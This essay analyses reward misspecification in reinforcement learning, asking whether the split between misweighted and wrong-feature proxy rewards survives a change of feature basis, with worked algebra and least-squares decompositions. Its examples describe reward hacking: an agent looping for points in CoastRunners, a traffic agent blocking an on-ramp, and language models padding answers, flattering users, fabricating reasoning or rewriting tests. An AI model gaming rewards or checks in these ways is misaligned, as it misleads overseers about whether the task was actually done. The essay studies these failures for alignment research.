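# Misweighted rewards and wrong-feature rewards: does the distinction depend on how the features are listed?

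## Rewards, features and the two kinds of error

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does. A reward function gives each outcome a number, and a training algorithm gradually changes the system to raise that number. The designer does not have to explain how to do the task, but someone has to supply the score, either by writing a formula or by training a second model to produce it. The score is usually a stand-in for what the designer wants.

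The *true reward* scores outcomes as the designer wants them scored, while the *proxy reward* is the function actually used to train or select the system. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommender system that is supposed to serve its users' well-being. Well-being is hard to measure, so the engineers use clicks or watch time instead. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward misspecified whenever the proxy does not rank outcomes in the same order as the true reward.

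A system that raises the proxy at the expense of the true reward is *reward hacking*. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Researchers trained an agent on the in-game score and assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. On average, it scored about 20 percent more than human players without needing to finish the course.

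### Rewards as weighted sums

"The two functions differ" is a poor diagnosis. To say how they differ, researchers often write a reward as a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable quantities such as a distance or a travel time. The number by which the reward multiplies a feature is its *weight*. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. Four features matter there: the horizontal distance to a laptop, the height above the table, the horizontal distance to a person, and how upright the cup stays. If φ₁(s), …, φₖ(s) are the values of the features in a state s, the reward of that state is

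R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

and the score of a whole movement is the sum over the states it passes through. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of movements as it was, so only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

The formula assumes a given list of features. Merker and colleagues note that an engineer may write the features by hand, learn them from data, or get them from a language model given a description of the task; they then assume that the robot has a candidate list. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make a similar assumption in one version of their method, where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. Under this assumption, only the weights can be wrong. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during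 Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) treats the assumption as a structural bias, and asks whether a robot arm new to a factory floor would have a feature for the orientation of a chair or the attachment of its legs.

The list of features is even harder to identify for the reward models that score chatbots' answers. Such a model takes a text as input and returns a number, and its developers need not have listed any features. An analyst who says that the model "overweights length" has supplied the list afterwards.

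In linear algebra, the *span* of a feature list is the set of all weighted sums of those features. Suppose the coffee robot measures only the distance to the laptop and the height above the table. The span then includes a reward with a large weight on the distance to the laptop and a small weight on the height, and also the reverse. A reward for keeping the cup upright lies outside the span, unless the cup's tilt happens to follow from those two measurements.

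A *change of basis* replaces one list of features with another that has the same span. For example, a driver might dislike each minute at a standstill three times as much as each minute in motion. If the features are moving time and standing time, the weights are −1 and −3. If the features are total time and standing time, the weights are −1 and −2, because total time already counts each standing minute once. A journey with 20 minutes of movement and 10 of standing scores −50 either way. The weight on standing time changes from −3 to −2, although the driver's preferences stay the same.

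Both of those lists are *feature bases*, meaning that no feature in either list is a weighted sum of the others in that list. Each reward in the span therefore has exactly one set of weights. If a single list contains moving, standing and total time, the driver's reward can have the weights −1, −3 and 0, or 0, −2 and −1, or infinitely many other combinations, so "the weight on standing time" no longer has a single value.

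### Three labels from a traffic simulation

The names for the errors come from Pan and colleagues, who built nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They explain their three labels with the traffic simulation, in which the AI system controls a few of the cars on a road network and a model of human driving controls the others. The true reward combines commute time with acceleration, which stands in for carbon emissions.

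In *misweighting*, the proxy contains both terms but penalizes acceleration too little. Pan and colleagues write that, in general, the proxy and true rewards "capture the same desiderata, but differ on their relative importance."

An *ontological* error, or *wrong-feature error*, occurs when the proxy and the true reward "use different desiderata to capture the same concept." In the example, the concept is congestion, which can be measured by average commute time or by average speed. Although fast traffic should mean short commutes, a system trained on average speed can keep it high by never letting a car merge from the on-ramp, which leaves the people in that car stuck there.

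A *scope error* occurs when the proxy measures the right thing over only part of the relevant space or time. For example, a city might monitor traffic speed only on highways because monitoring every road is too expensive. A system trained on the highway speeds can then push congestion onto local streets.

Pan and colleagues offered the labels "to help interpret these proxies", and their argument doesn't depend on the labels being exact. They study what happens to the true reward as the system optimizing the proxy grows more capable. They give no rule for telling one desideratum from another, and they do not claim that every faulty reward falls under exactly one label.

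Their use of the labels is correspondingly loose. Four of the nine proxies count as misweighted, four as ontological and one as a scope error. Two of the ontological proxies replace one feature with another, as in the traffic example. One uses average speed instead of commute time, and the other uses a patient's health risk instead of the expected cost of treatment. The COVID proxy drops the political cost from a true reward that balances economic, health and political costs, while the Riverraid proxy adds a penalty for shooting. The ontological label therefore covers replacing, dropping and adding features. But dropping a cost produces exactly the same scores as giving it a weight of zero, which sounds much like misweighting.

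The scope label has a similar complication. The proxy with this label measures speed near the merge, whereas the true traffic reward concerns commute times and accelerations, so the two differ in the quantity measured as well as in the stretch of road covered.

The labels matter to someone who has to repair a reward, because each suggests a different fix. "Misweighted" suggests keeping the features and adjusting their weights, while "wrong feature" suggests that no adjustment will work and someone has to measure something new. The robot in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) chooses between similar fixes by estimating how well its current features explain a person's input. If the estimate is above a threshold, the robot updates its reward as usual. If it is below, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

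If a feature is missing, adjusting the weights will not reach the true reward. Adding features too readily causes a different problem. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how a robot that learns a new feature whenever it detects a mismatch, even when it already has the feature but learned it badly, ends up with an ever longer list of features and more chances to pick up spurious correlations.

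### Other ways of sorting the failures

A separate set of terms describes how a proxy fails under optimization, whatever its features are. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimizing a proxy can destroy its relationship with the goal.

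*Regressional* Goodhart requires only an imperfect proxy, because selecting for a high value of the proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the proxy is the goal plus random noise, so the highest scorers tend to have both real merit and lucky noise. Every inexact measure has this problem.

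*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge's readings may track storm damage well until the wind exceeds the highest speed the gauge can register.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the optimizer's own intervention breaks the relationship between the measure and the goal. A teacher who alters test scores raises the measure without teaching the students more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a version for language models: if informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to use length as a feature, and selecting on its score then yields longer answers that are no better.

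*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals whose behavior breaks the relationship. The usual example is the (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

Manheim and Garrabrant treat the goal and the proxy as two functions that assign a number to each state of a system. They use no feature list, so rewriting a list cannot turn one mechanism into another. But a mechanism describes an episode of optimization, including how much pressure is applied and which agents are present, so the two functions alone are not enough to identify it. Manheim and Garrabrant also say that the mechanisms often occur together, so several may apply to a single bad proxy.

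More recent classifications mostly use other criteria. Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking by what the system exploits. At the level of features, the system pads its answers or flatters the user. At the level of representations, it finds shortcuts that the evaluator cannot distinguish from honest work, such as a fabricated chain of reasoning that ends in the right answer. It may also exploit the evaluator, by taking advantage of the judging model's biases, or the environment, by rewriting the tests it has to pass.

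"Feature" here means a surface trait that goes with high scores, which is a narrower sense than in the weighted sum. Wang and colleagues' account of padding also shows how easily the two errors are conflated. They say that a reward model weights the dimensions of quality imperfectly, which describes a proxy with the right terms but the wrong weights. They also say that length gets into the score because it correlates with quality, which describes a proxy with a term that does not belong in it.

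Dharna and colleagues distinguish cases where the reward is flawed from cases where the environment has a bug or a missing constraint. The usual repair is to change what the agent gets rewarded for in the first case and to fix the environment in the second. They call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the environment specify the task jointly. One of their own examples supports this. Agents in the strategy game StarCraft II earned reward for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that regenerate, and the agents learned to let the shields recover so that they could damage them again. Dharna and colleagues classify this as a flawed reward, but a designer could stop it by changing either the reward or how shields work.

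*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) offers another scheme, with six categories of reward hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts errors in a reward by their effect on training. For instance, a middling score for a bad answer may be too low to cause hacking but still stall the system near that answer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining the different mechanisms of reward hacking into one rate.

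### What the label could be a property of

The labels "misweighted" and "wrong feature" could describe any of three things, and the COVID proxy is a convenient case for comparing them.

The label "misweighted" or "wrong-feature" might depend only on the true reward and the proxy. Two analysts given the same two rewards would then have to agree on the label, however each wrote the functions down. This is the most natural reading of a sentence like "this reward is misweighted". It is also the easiest to refute, since one rewriting that changes the label but none of the scores would be enough.

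Or the label might describe the pair together with a feature list, much as the weight on standing time was −3 with one list and −2 with another. An analyst who lists health, economic and political cost will find that the two rewards share three features, one with zero weight in the proxy. An analyst who lists only the features each reward uses will find one missing from the proxy. Both are right about the list they used, so the label is incomplete unless the list is given with it.

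The remaining possibility is that the label describes what the designer can measure and which parts of the reward she can change. Suppose a government already tracks public discontent every week, but somebody set its weight in the proxy reward to zero. The designer can fix this by changing a number. If nobody tracked discontent, she would have to build a survey, which would take months. The true reward and the proxy are the same two functions in both cases, and they can be written with the same list of features.

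## Testing a label by rewriting the feature list

If "misweighted" described only the true reward and the proxy, no change of feature list could turn it into "wrong-feature". This can be checked on paper. First, write both rewards as weighted sums over a single list, adding any feature that either of them needs. If one feature is a weighted sum of the others, remove it and adjust the remaining weights, so that each reward has exactly one set of weights. Then read off the label:

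- If both rewards put non-zero weights on the same features but in different proportions, the proxy is misweighted.
- If the true reward has a weight on some feature and the proxy has none, the proxy omits that feature.
- If only the proxy has a weight on some feature, that feature is spurious.

The last step is to replace the feature list with another that has the same span, work out the new weights, and determine the label again. Each reward must give every outcome the same score as before. If a score changes, the algebra contains a mistake.

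### One pair of rewards under three lists

Suppose each outcome has two measured quantities, x₁ and x₂. The true reward is x₁ + x₂ and the proxy is x₁. If the features are listed as x₁ and x₂, the true reward has weights 1 and 1, and the proxy has weights 1 and 0, so the proxy omits x₂.

Now let u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂. Adding the two equations gives u + v = 2x₁, so the proxy, x₁, is u/2 + v/2, while the true reward is u. An analyst who starts from this list finds that the proxy contains the one feature that matters, u, plus a spurious one, v.

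For a third list, let p = x₁ − x₂/2 and q = x₂/2. The proxy, x₁, is then p + q, and the true reward, x₁ + x₂, is p + 3q. Both rewards now use both features, and the error is pure misweighting because the proxy gives q a third of the weight it should have.

Suppose the system has to choose one of three outcomes:

| Outcome (x₁, x₂) | u | v | p | q | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
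| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | −3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |

A system that maximizes the proxy picks (3, 0) and gets a true reward of 3, when it could have had 4 by picking (2, 2). The choice and the loss are the same whichever pair of columns the analyst uses to calculate the scores.

Researchers use lists like the second one, with the true reward itself as a feature. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes a reward learned from people's preferences as α times the true acceptability of an answer plus (1 − α) times a spurious component, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures alignment. The example above fits this formula with α = 0.5 and v as the spurious component. It also fits with α = 0.9 and x₁ − 9x₂ as the spurious component, because 0.9(x₁ + x₂) + 0.1(x₁ − 9x₂) = x₁. The same proxy is therefore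 50 percent or 90 percent aligned, depending on which component the analyst counts as spurious.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) also uses the true reward as a feature. Its proxies mix the true reward with a second feature, the value of a state, which is roughly the reward a system can expect to collect from that state onward. A designer produces such a mix by rewarding a useful position for its own sake. The true reward and the environment determine the value of each state, so the analyst does not choose the second feature, and its share of the mix is a single number.

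### The construction for any two rewards

The trick works for any proxy P and true reward T, as long as neither is a multiple of the other.

If the two features are P and T themselves, the proxy has weights 1 and 0, and the true reward has weights 0 and 1. The two rewards have no feature in common, so the wrong-feature error is complete.

Now define

p = (3P − T)/2 and q = (T − P)/2.

Combining these gives p + q = P and p + 3q = T. P and T are therefore weighted sums of p and q, and vice versa, so the two lists have the same span. p and q also can't be multiples of each other. If they were, P and T would both be multiples of a single function, so one would be a multiple of the other, which the starting assumption rules out. So p and q form a proper feature basis, and in that basis the error is pure misweighting.

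The other two labels are just as easy to get. If the features are P and T − P, the true reward is their sum and the proxy omits T − P. If the features are T and P − T, the proxy is their sum and P − T is spurious. When the original list has more than two features, the analyst can keep enough of them to complete the basis and give them zero weight in both rewards.

The construction works only if P is not a multiple of T. If P is a positive multiple of T, the two rank all outcomes in the same order, so there is no error to label. If P is a negative multiple of T, it ranks all outcomes in the reverse order, and in every list, P uses the same features as T with the signs of their weights reversed.

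The size of a weighting error also depends on the list. The 3 in the construction can be replaced by any k other than 1. Setting q = (T − P)/(k − 1) and p = P − q makes the proxy p + q and the true reward p + kq. With k = 1.01, the running example has q = 100x₂ and p = x₁ − 100x₂, and the proxy's weight on q is only about 1 percent too small. The system still picks (3, 0) and gets a true reward of 3 instead of 4.

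Slightly faulty instruments can have the same effect as switching to p and q, even if nobody would choose to measure p or q. Suppose two gauges are meant to measure x₁ and x₂, but each also picks up 1 percent of the other quantity, so the readings are y₁ = x₁ + 0.01x₂ and y₂ = x₂ + 0.01x₁. In terms of these readings, the true reward has weights of about 0.99 and 0.99, and the proxy has weights of about 1 and −0.01, so the proxy no longer omits anything. A feature is omitted only if its weight is exactly zero, and almost any change of basis makes that weight nonzero.

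### One feature for every state and action

In a decision problem with finitely many states and actions, there is one list that turns every error into misweighting. A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the value of a policy π as

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where the sum runs over every state s and action a. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy is expected to do so, with later occasions counting for less. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the same formula with the counts scaled to add up to 1.

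In a problem with finitely many states and actions, a policy's expected return is a weighted sum in which the features are the visit counts and the weights are the rewards. Any reward in such a problem is a table of numbers R(s, a), so the true reward and the proxy always share this list of features, whatever they were meant to measure. Commute time, average speed and political cost are ways to calculate the entries. Because the entries are the weights, any error in the proxy is a wrong weight.

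A zero in the proxy's table would look like an omitted feature if the true reward's table had a nonzero entry in the same place. But adding a large enough constant to every entry in both tables removes all the zeros without changing how either table ranks policies. The rankings stay the same because, in the setting that Skalse and colleagues study, every policy's visit counts add up to the same total, so the constant raises every policy's value equally.

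Scope errors become misweightings in the same way. For the city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways, a state is the whole traffic situation, including the local streets. When the highways are clear and the local streets are jammed, the proxy's entry for that state is too high, which is a wrong weight. With a coarser list, where x₁ is the speed on the highways, x₂ is the speed on the local streets, and the city cares about both equally, this is the running example again. The scope error can therefore be written as an omitted feature, a spurious feature or a misweighting.

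For language models, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* takes a similar approach. It compares each possible output's proxy score with its true score and classifies errors by those two numbers. One class, for example, is a high proxy score for a bad answer. The classification doesn't refer to length, tone or any other feature of the answer, so there is no feature list to rewrite.

A list with one feature for each state and action is of little use for repairing a reward by hand. Laidlaw and colleagues note that all their test environments except one small grid world have very large or infinite sets of states, which is too many for anyone to set the weights one at a time. But because any reward error can be described as wrong weights on this list, calling an error a misweighting is uninformative unless we also say which features the weights are on.

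### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate their theory with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The robot earns a fixed reward for each room it cleans, so a reward function is a list of three numbers. They simplify the true reward in two ways that correspond closely to the two labels.

The first way to form a proxy is to leave rooms out. Suppose the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. If the proxy is [1, 1, 0], which ignores the kitchen, the two rewards never rank a pair of cleaning plans in opposite orders. But the proxy [1, 0, 0] ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning only the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks them the other way, giving 1 for the attic and 2 for the other two.

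The second is to flatten the weights. Suppose the proxy is [1, 1, 1]. If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy and the true reward never rank two plans in opposite orders. If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 3], the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although their true rewards are 2.5 and 3.

Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards *hackable* if the proxy and the true reward rank some two policies in opposite orders. For the robot, this means that the rewards strictly disagree about which of two sets of rooms is better. They prove that this one condition covers any finite number of rooms, and it applies to both dropped rooms and flattened weights. They see no obvious way to turn it into simple rules about which omissions or simplifications are safe.

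The condition needs no separate clause for each type of error, as rewriting the feature list shows. Let n be the number of rooms cleaned, and use n, the bedroom and the kitchen as the features. The true reward [1, 1.5, 2] becomes n + 0.5 × bedroom + 1 × kitchen, and the flat proxy becomes n, so the error in the weights is now the omission of two features. The true reward [1, 1, 1] becomes n, and the proxy that ignored the kitchen becomes n − kitchen, so the omitted room is now a spurious penalty for cleaning the kitchen. Relisting the features doesn't change how each reward ranks the cleaning plans, so it doesn't change whether each pair is hackable.

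The answer does change if the robot may act at random. Suppose one robot tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy [1, 1, 0], which was safe before, gives the first ½ and the second 0, while the true reward gives them ½ and 1. The flattened proxy, also safe before, fails too. It ranks a robot that always cleans the attic above one that cleans the kitchen with probability 0.9, although their true rewards are 1 and 1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if all randomized policies are allowed, a pair of rewards is hackable unless both rank the policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same value. Hackability therefore depends on which policies the system can follow, not on the label.

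### Relabelling the nine proxies

The same exercise works on the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues built. The last column of this table gives one alternative description of each.

| Environment | Proxy | Original label | Alternative description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Underpenalizes acceleration | Misweighting | True reward plus a spurious bonus for acceleration |
| Traffic | Underpenalizes lane changes | Misweighting | True reward plus a spurious bonus for lane changes |
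| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Weight of zero on commute time; weight on speed that should be zero |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Scope | Weight of zero on commute time; weight on speed near the merge that should be zero |
| COVID | Underpenalizes health cost | Misweighting | True reward plus a spurious bonus for illness |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Weight of zero on political cost |
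| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | True reward plus a spurious bonus for jerky movement |
| Riverraid | Includes a shooting penalty | Ontological | Weight on shooting that should be zero |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Weight of zero on insulin cost, if risk stands in for hospital cost |

All four misweightings can be rewritten in the same way. Suppose the true traffic reward subtracts commute time and acceleration, and the proxy gives acceleration only a tenth of its proper weight. The proxy then equals the true reward plus 0.9 times acceleration. An analyst who lists the true reward as one feature and acceleration as another will classify acceleration as a spurious feature.

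In Liu and colleagues' version, the COVID proxy that ignores political cost has weights of 10 on infections, 0.1 on keeping restrictions low and 0.01 on changing them smoothly. The true reward has the same three weights plus a weight of 10 on the political term. With all four features in one list, the proxy's only error is that its weight on the political term is 0 instead of 10. If a zero weight means the feature is missing, the general construction can remove the zero. Call the political term m, so that the true reward is the proxy plus 10m. Let q be 5m and let p be the proxy minus 5m. The proxy is then p + q and the true reward is p + 3q.

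The traffic proxy that replaces commute time with speed needs two corrections when all four features are listed. Liu and colleagues give it weights of 1 on speed, 1 on acceleration and 0.1 on headway, the gap between cars. The true reward has the same weights, but with commute time in place of speed. Correcting the proxy therefore means changing its weight on speed from 1 to 0 and its weight on commute time from 0 to 1.

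Laidlaw and colleagues describe the true reward in their traffic environment as negative total commute time, with no other features. A proxy based on average speed shares no features with that reward. In Liu and colleagues' description, the two rewards share two features out of three.

Pan and colleagues describe the second Riverraid proxy in two ways. In their summary table, they say that the true objective is to score points with smooth movement and that the proxy includes a shooting penalty. This sounds like one extra term, whose weight should be zero. In the text, they say that they rewarded the plane for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and that the true reward was the game score. By that description, the proxy also replaces the score with survival time.

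The glucose proxy is a borderline case. Its true reward is the patient's expected treatment cost, including hospital visits and insulin. The proxy is a medical risk measure that reflects the patient's likelihood of an acute episode of low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues price an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. If the risk measure were exactly the probability of an emergency visit, the expected hospital bill would be $1,350 times the risk. The proxy would then have the right feature for hospital costs, and its only fault would be a weight of zero on insulin. But the measure only reflects the likelihood of an acute episode, and it may not track the hospital bill exactly. To the extent that it doesn't, the proxy uses the wrong feature for hospital costs as well as leaving out insulin.

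Later work has swapped the proxy and the true reward in this environment. Laidlaw and colleagues take the patient's health as the true reward and use a proxy that favors saving money on insulin. Liu and colleagues describe that proxy as the expected cost to the patient. If cost is the proxy and risk is the true reward, then the price of insulin goes from being missing from the proxy to being a spurious part of it.

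### Changing the basis and enlarging the span

Going from x₁ and x₂ to u and v, or to p and q, is a change of basis, so the span stays the same. Adding political cost to the COVID proxy's list, however, enlarges the span if the proxy's three features don't determine political cost. The designer can then produce rewards that no weighting of the old features could. The span is larger even while the new feature has a weight of zero and the proxy's scores are unchanged.

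A simple way to tell the moves apart is to remove redundant features and count the rest. A change of basis keeps the count the same, while enlarging the span increases it.

The two are easy to confuse because the first step of the test, writing both rewards in one list, often enlarges the span unnoticed. Relabeling an omission as a misweighting doesn't remove the need for new measurements. To calculate p = x₁ − x₂/2, someone still has to measure x₂. In the general construction, p and q are both made from the true reward, so a designer who can measure only the proxy's features cannot calculate either one unless the true reward was already in the span of those features.

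Liu and colleagues make both moves in a single paper. Their method trains a system to do well under the worst reward that is still correlated with the proxy to a given degree. To make the version with known features easier to solve, they replace those features with combinations that are uncorrelated and equal in scale over the behavior of a reference policy. This change of basis works only if the reference policy visits situations varied enough to keep the features distinct. If two features always rose and fell together there, no calculation based on those situations could separate the two. They report checking this condition in their experiments.

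Even a plain change of basis, which leaves the span the same, can change which rewards are permitted if another rule restricts the weights. Liu and colleagues require that no weight be negative, and they apply this rule to the original weights before the change and to the new weights after it. The two versions of the rule generally permit different rewards. In the running example, the reward x₂ has weights 0 and 1 on x₁ and x₂, so it satisfies the rule. Its weights on u and v are ½ and −½, so it violates the rule after the change.

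Liu and colleagues make the second move when they evaluate the trained systems, calculating the worst-case linear reward once with the proxy's features and once with the true reward's features. For traffic, the second list has commute time instead of speed, and for COVID it adds political cost. The systems trained without any assumed feature list did almost as well on the second test as on the first, while those trained with the proxy's list did worse. For traffic, their training had covered many weightings of speed, acceleration and headway, but none that included commute time.

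## Restating the distinction so that it survives rewriting

The labels in the previous section changed with the feature list because they came from comparing weights, which are defined only relative to a list. A more durable distinction has to depend on something that doesn't change when the features are rewritten. The table gives three versions of the distinction, from least to most robust.

| Version | Question | Rewritings it survives | A rewriting that can change the answer |
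|---|---|---|---|
| Feature test | Do the two rewards use the same features? | Renaming a feature or changing its units | Replacing x₁ and x₂ with p and q |
| Span test | Is the true reward in the span of the proxy's features? | Every change of basis | Replacing a car's speed with its time per meter |
| Information test | Is the true reward any function at all of the proxy's features? | Every one-to-one recoding | Replacing the cars' individual speeds with their average |

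If the answer is "no", the error is a wrong-feature error. If it is "yes", the designer has the right features but has combined them wrongly. The fault is then in the weights under the first two tests, but under the information test it may also be in the formula.

For the span and information tests, "the proxy's features" are the quantities the proxy adds up, plus any that somebody already measures but gives zero weight. The analyst may not add a feature that only the true reward needs. Without this rule, the analyst could list the true reward itself as a feature, and every proxy would pass.

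A proxy passes the span test if some set of weights on its features reproduces the true reward, up to a constant that doesn't affect the ranking of outcomes. A change of basis can't alter the result, because it leaves the span the same. A proxy fails the information test if even one pair of outcomes has identical feature values but different true rewards, since any formula based on those features gives both outcomes the same score.

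The span test treats an unnecessary feature, such as a shooting penalty added to an otherwise correct reward, as a weighting error. It treats the COVID proxy that ignores political cost as a weighting error only if the government already tracks that cost or the other features determine it.

### Speed and commute time over 1,000 meters

The traffic proxy that replaces commute time with average speed shows how the tests can give different results. If every car drives 1,000 meters at a constant speed, a car traveling at v meters per second takes 1,000/v seconds.

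If all the cars drive at 20 m/s, the mean commute is 50 seconds. If half drive at 10 m/s and half at 30 m/s, the mean speed is still 20 m/s, but the slow cars take 100 seconds and the fast ones 33.3, so the mean commute is 66.7 seconds. Mean speed therefore fails the information test, and no weight or formula applied to it can recover the mean commute time.

A system can exploit this gap. If it holds one of 20 cars to 1 m/s, and this lets the other 19 speed up from 20 to 22 m/s, the mean speed rises from 20 to 20.95 m/s, but the mean commute also rises, from 50 to 93 seconds. This is roughly why blocking the on-ramp raised the average speed in the simulation by Pan and colleagues, where cars on the main road greatly outnumbered those waiting to merge.

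Now suppose the designer records each car's speed separately. Commute time is a function of those speeds, so the list passes the information test. It fails the span test because 1,000/v is not a weighted sum of speeds. Going from 10 to 20 m/s saves 50 seconds and going from 20 to 30 m/s saves 16.7, but a fixed weight on speed would make the two savings equal. If the designer instead records 1/v, the time per meter, commute time is 1,000 times that feature and the list also passes the span test. Recoding speed this way uses the same sensors and keeps the same information, but it is not a change of basis.

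Even the kind of average matters. If the designer divides the total distance by the total driving time, the mixed traffic averages 15 m/s rather than 20, and dividing 1,000 meters by that speed gives the correct mean commute, 66.7 seconds. This version of "average speed" passes the information test as long as every car completes the 1,000 meters.

### Proxies as lossy compression

The information test is closely related to an account of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues. In their account, the true reward depends on many qualities of an answer, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. An evaluator compresses those qualities into a score and so gives different behaviors the same score. Training then pushes the system toward whichever of the equally scored behaviors is easiest to produce.

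An evaluator that checks only whether the final answer is correct can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same value on its one feature. If the designer cares about the difference, the proxy fails the information test.

Equal scores are not enough to show this, though. Take the proxy p + q and the true reward p + 3q from the previous section. The outcomes (2, 0) and (1, 1) both get a proxy score of 2, although their true rewards are 2 and 4. The features distinguish the two outcomes, and the difference is lost only when the proxy adds them up, so changing a weight is enough to fix it. The analyst has to compare the feature values as well as the final scores to tell the two cases apart.

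For a reward model that reads a whole text, the test depends on what counts as a feature. If every word counts, the only qualities that fail are those the text doesn't determine. Whether some code was tested is one such quality, since two identical answers may both report a successful test when only one of the tests took place.

### Splitting an error into weights and residual

A true reward barely outside the span fails a yes-or-no test just as one far outside it does. *Least squares*, the standard method for fitting a weighted sum to data, measures how far outside the span the reward lies.

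First choose a distribution of outcomes, which states how often each one occurs, and express every quantity as a deviation from its average. Let T be the true reward, P the proxy, and φ₁, …, φₖ the proxy's features. Then find the weights b₁, …, bₖ that minimize the average of

(T − b₁φ₁ − … − bₖφₖ)².

Let B be the weighted sum with those weights. It is the best approximation to the true reward that the proxy's features allow. The error now splits into two parts:

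T − P = (B − P) + (T − B).

The *weight part*, B − P, is a weighted sum of the proxy's features, so better weights can remove all of it. The *residual*, T − B, is the part of T that no weighting of those features can reproduce.

The residual is uncorrelated with each feature. If it were correlated with one, a small change in that feature's weight would reduce the average squared error, and B would not be the best fit. The weight part is a weighted sum of the same features, so it is also uncorrelated with the residual. The average squares of the two parts therefore add up to the average square of the whole error.

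Since only relative weights matter, we should first rescale the proxy P to bring it as close as possible to the true reward T. Let ρ be the correlation between P and T, and R the correlation between B and T. If ρ is positive, the rescaled proxy misses a share 1 − ρ² of the true reward's variance. This share is the sum of the weight part, R² − ρ², and the residual, 1 − R².

Suppose the true reward is x₁ + x₂ + x₃, where the three quantities are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The designer measures x₁ and x₂ but rewards only x₁. Then ρ² is 1/3 and R² is 2/3. The proxy misses two thirds of the variance in the true reward, one third because x₂ has the wrong weight and one third because the designer doesn't measure x₃.

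A change of basis doesn't affect this split. B is the reward in the span closest to T, and a new basis changes B's weights but not which rewards are in the span. Enlarging the span can change the split. If the designer starts measuring x₃, the residual disappears and the whole error is in the weights. With one feature for each state-action pair, the residual is always zero, because those features can express any reward.

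The same idea resolves an ambiguity in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, where the proxy x₁ came out as either 50 percent or 90 percent aligned with x₁ + x₂. If x₁ and x₂ have equal variances and the spurious component must be uncorrelated with the true reward, that component is x₁ − x₂ rather than x₁ − 9x₂, so the proxy is 50 percent aligned.

A similar calculation works for the information test. It replaces B with the best function of any shape, which is the average true reward among outcomes with the same feature values. The residual divides into a part that a better formula can remove and a part that needs new measurements. If a single car drives at 10, 20 or 30 m/s equally often, the best weight on speed explains 92 percent of the variance in its commute time. A better formula would remove all of the other 8 percent, since speed determines the time exactly.

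If the three speeds are 1, 20 and 39 m/s instead, the part due to the formula grows to 23 percent. The rewards and the feature are unchanged, so the increase comes only from the distribution of speeds.

### How optimization changes the split

The running example shows how much the distribution matters. The true reward is x₁ + x₂, and the designer measures only x₁. Let both quantities have a variance of 1 and a correlation of r. The variance of the true reward is then 2 + 2r, and its covariance with x₁ is 1 + r, which is also the best weight on x₁. The best fit has a variance of (1 + r)², leaving a residual variance of

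2 + 2r − (1 + r)² = 1 − r².

Dividing by 2 + 2r gives the residual's share of the variance, (1 − r)/2.

| r | Best weight on x₁ | Variance of true reward | Residual variance | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.19 | 5% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 95% |

The residual variance is the same at r = 0.9 and r = −0.9, but x₁ is a better guide to the true reward at r = 0.9. An extra unit of x₁ goes with 1.9 extra units of true reward when the two quantities rise together, but with only 0.1 when one falls as the other rises.

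Training can cause this kind of change. Before training, outcomes that are good on x₁ may also be good on x₂, so r is high. A system rewarded only for x₁ then has a reason to take resources away from x₂, which can make r negative. An analyst calculating the split would report a 5 percent residual before training but might report 95 percent afterward.

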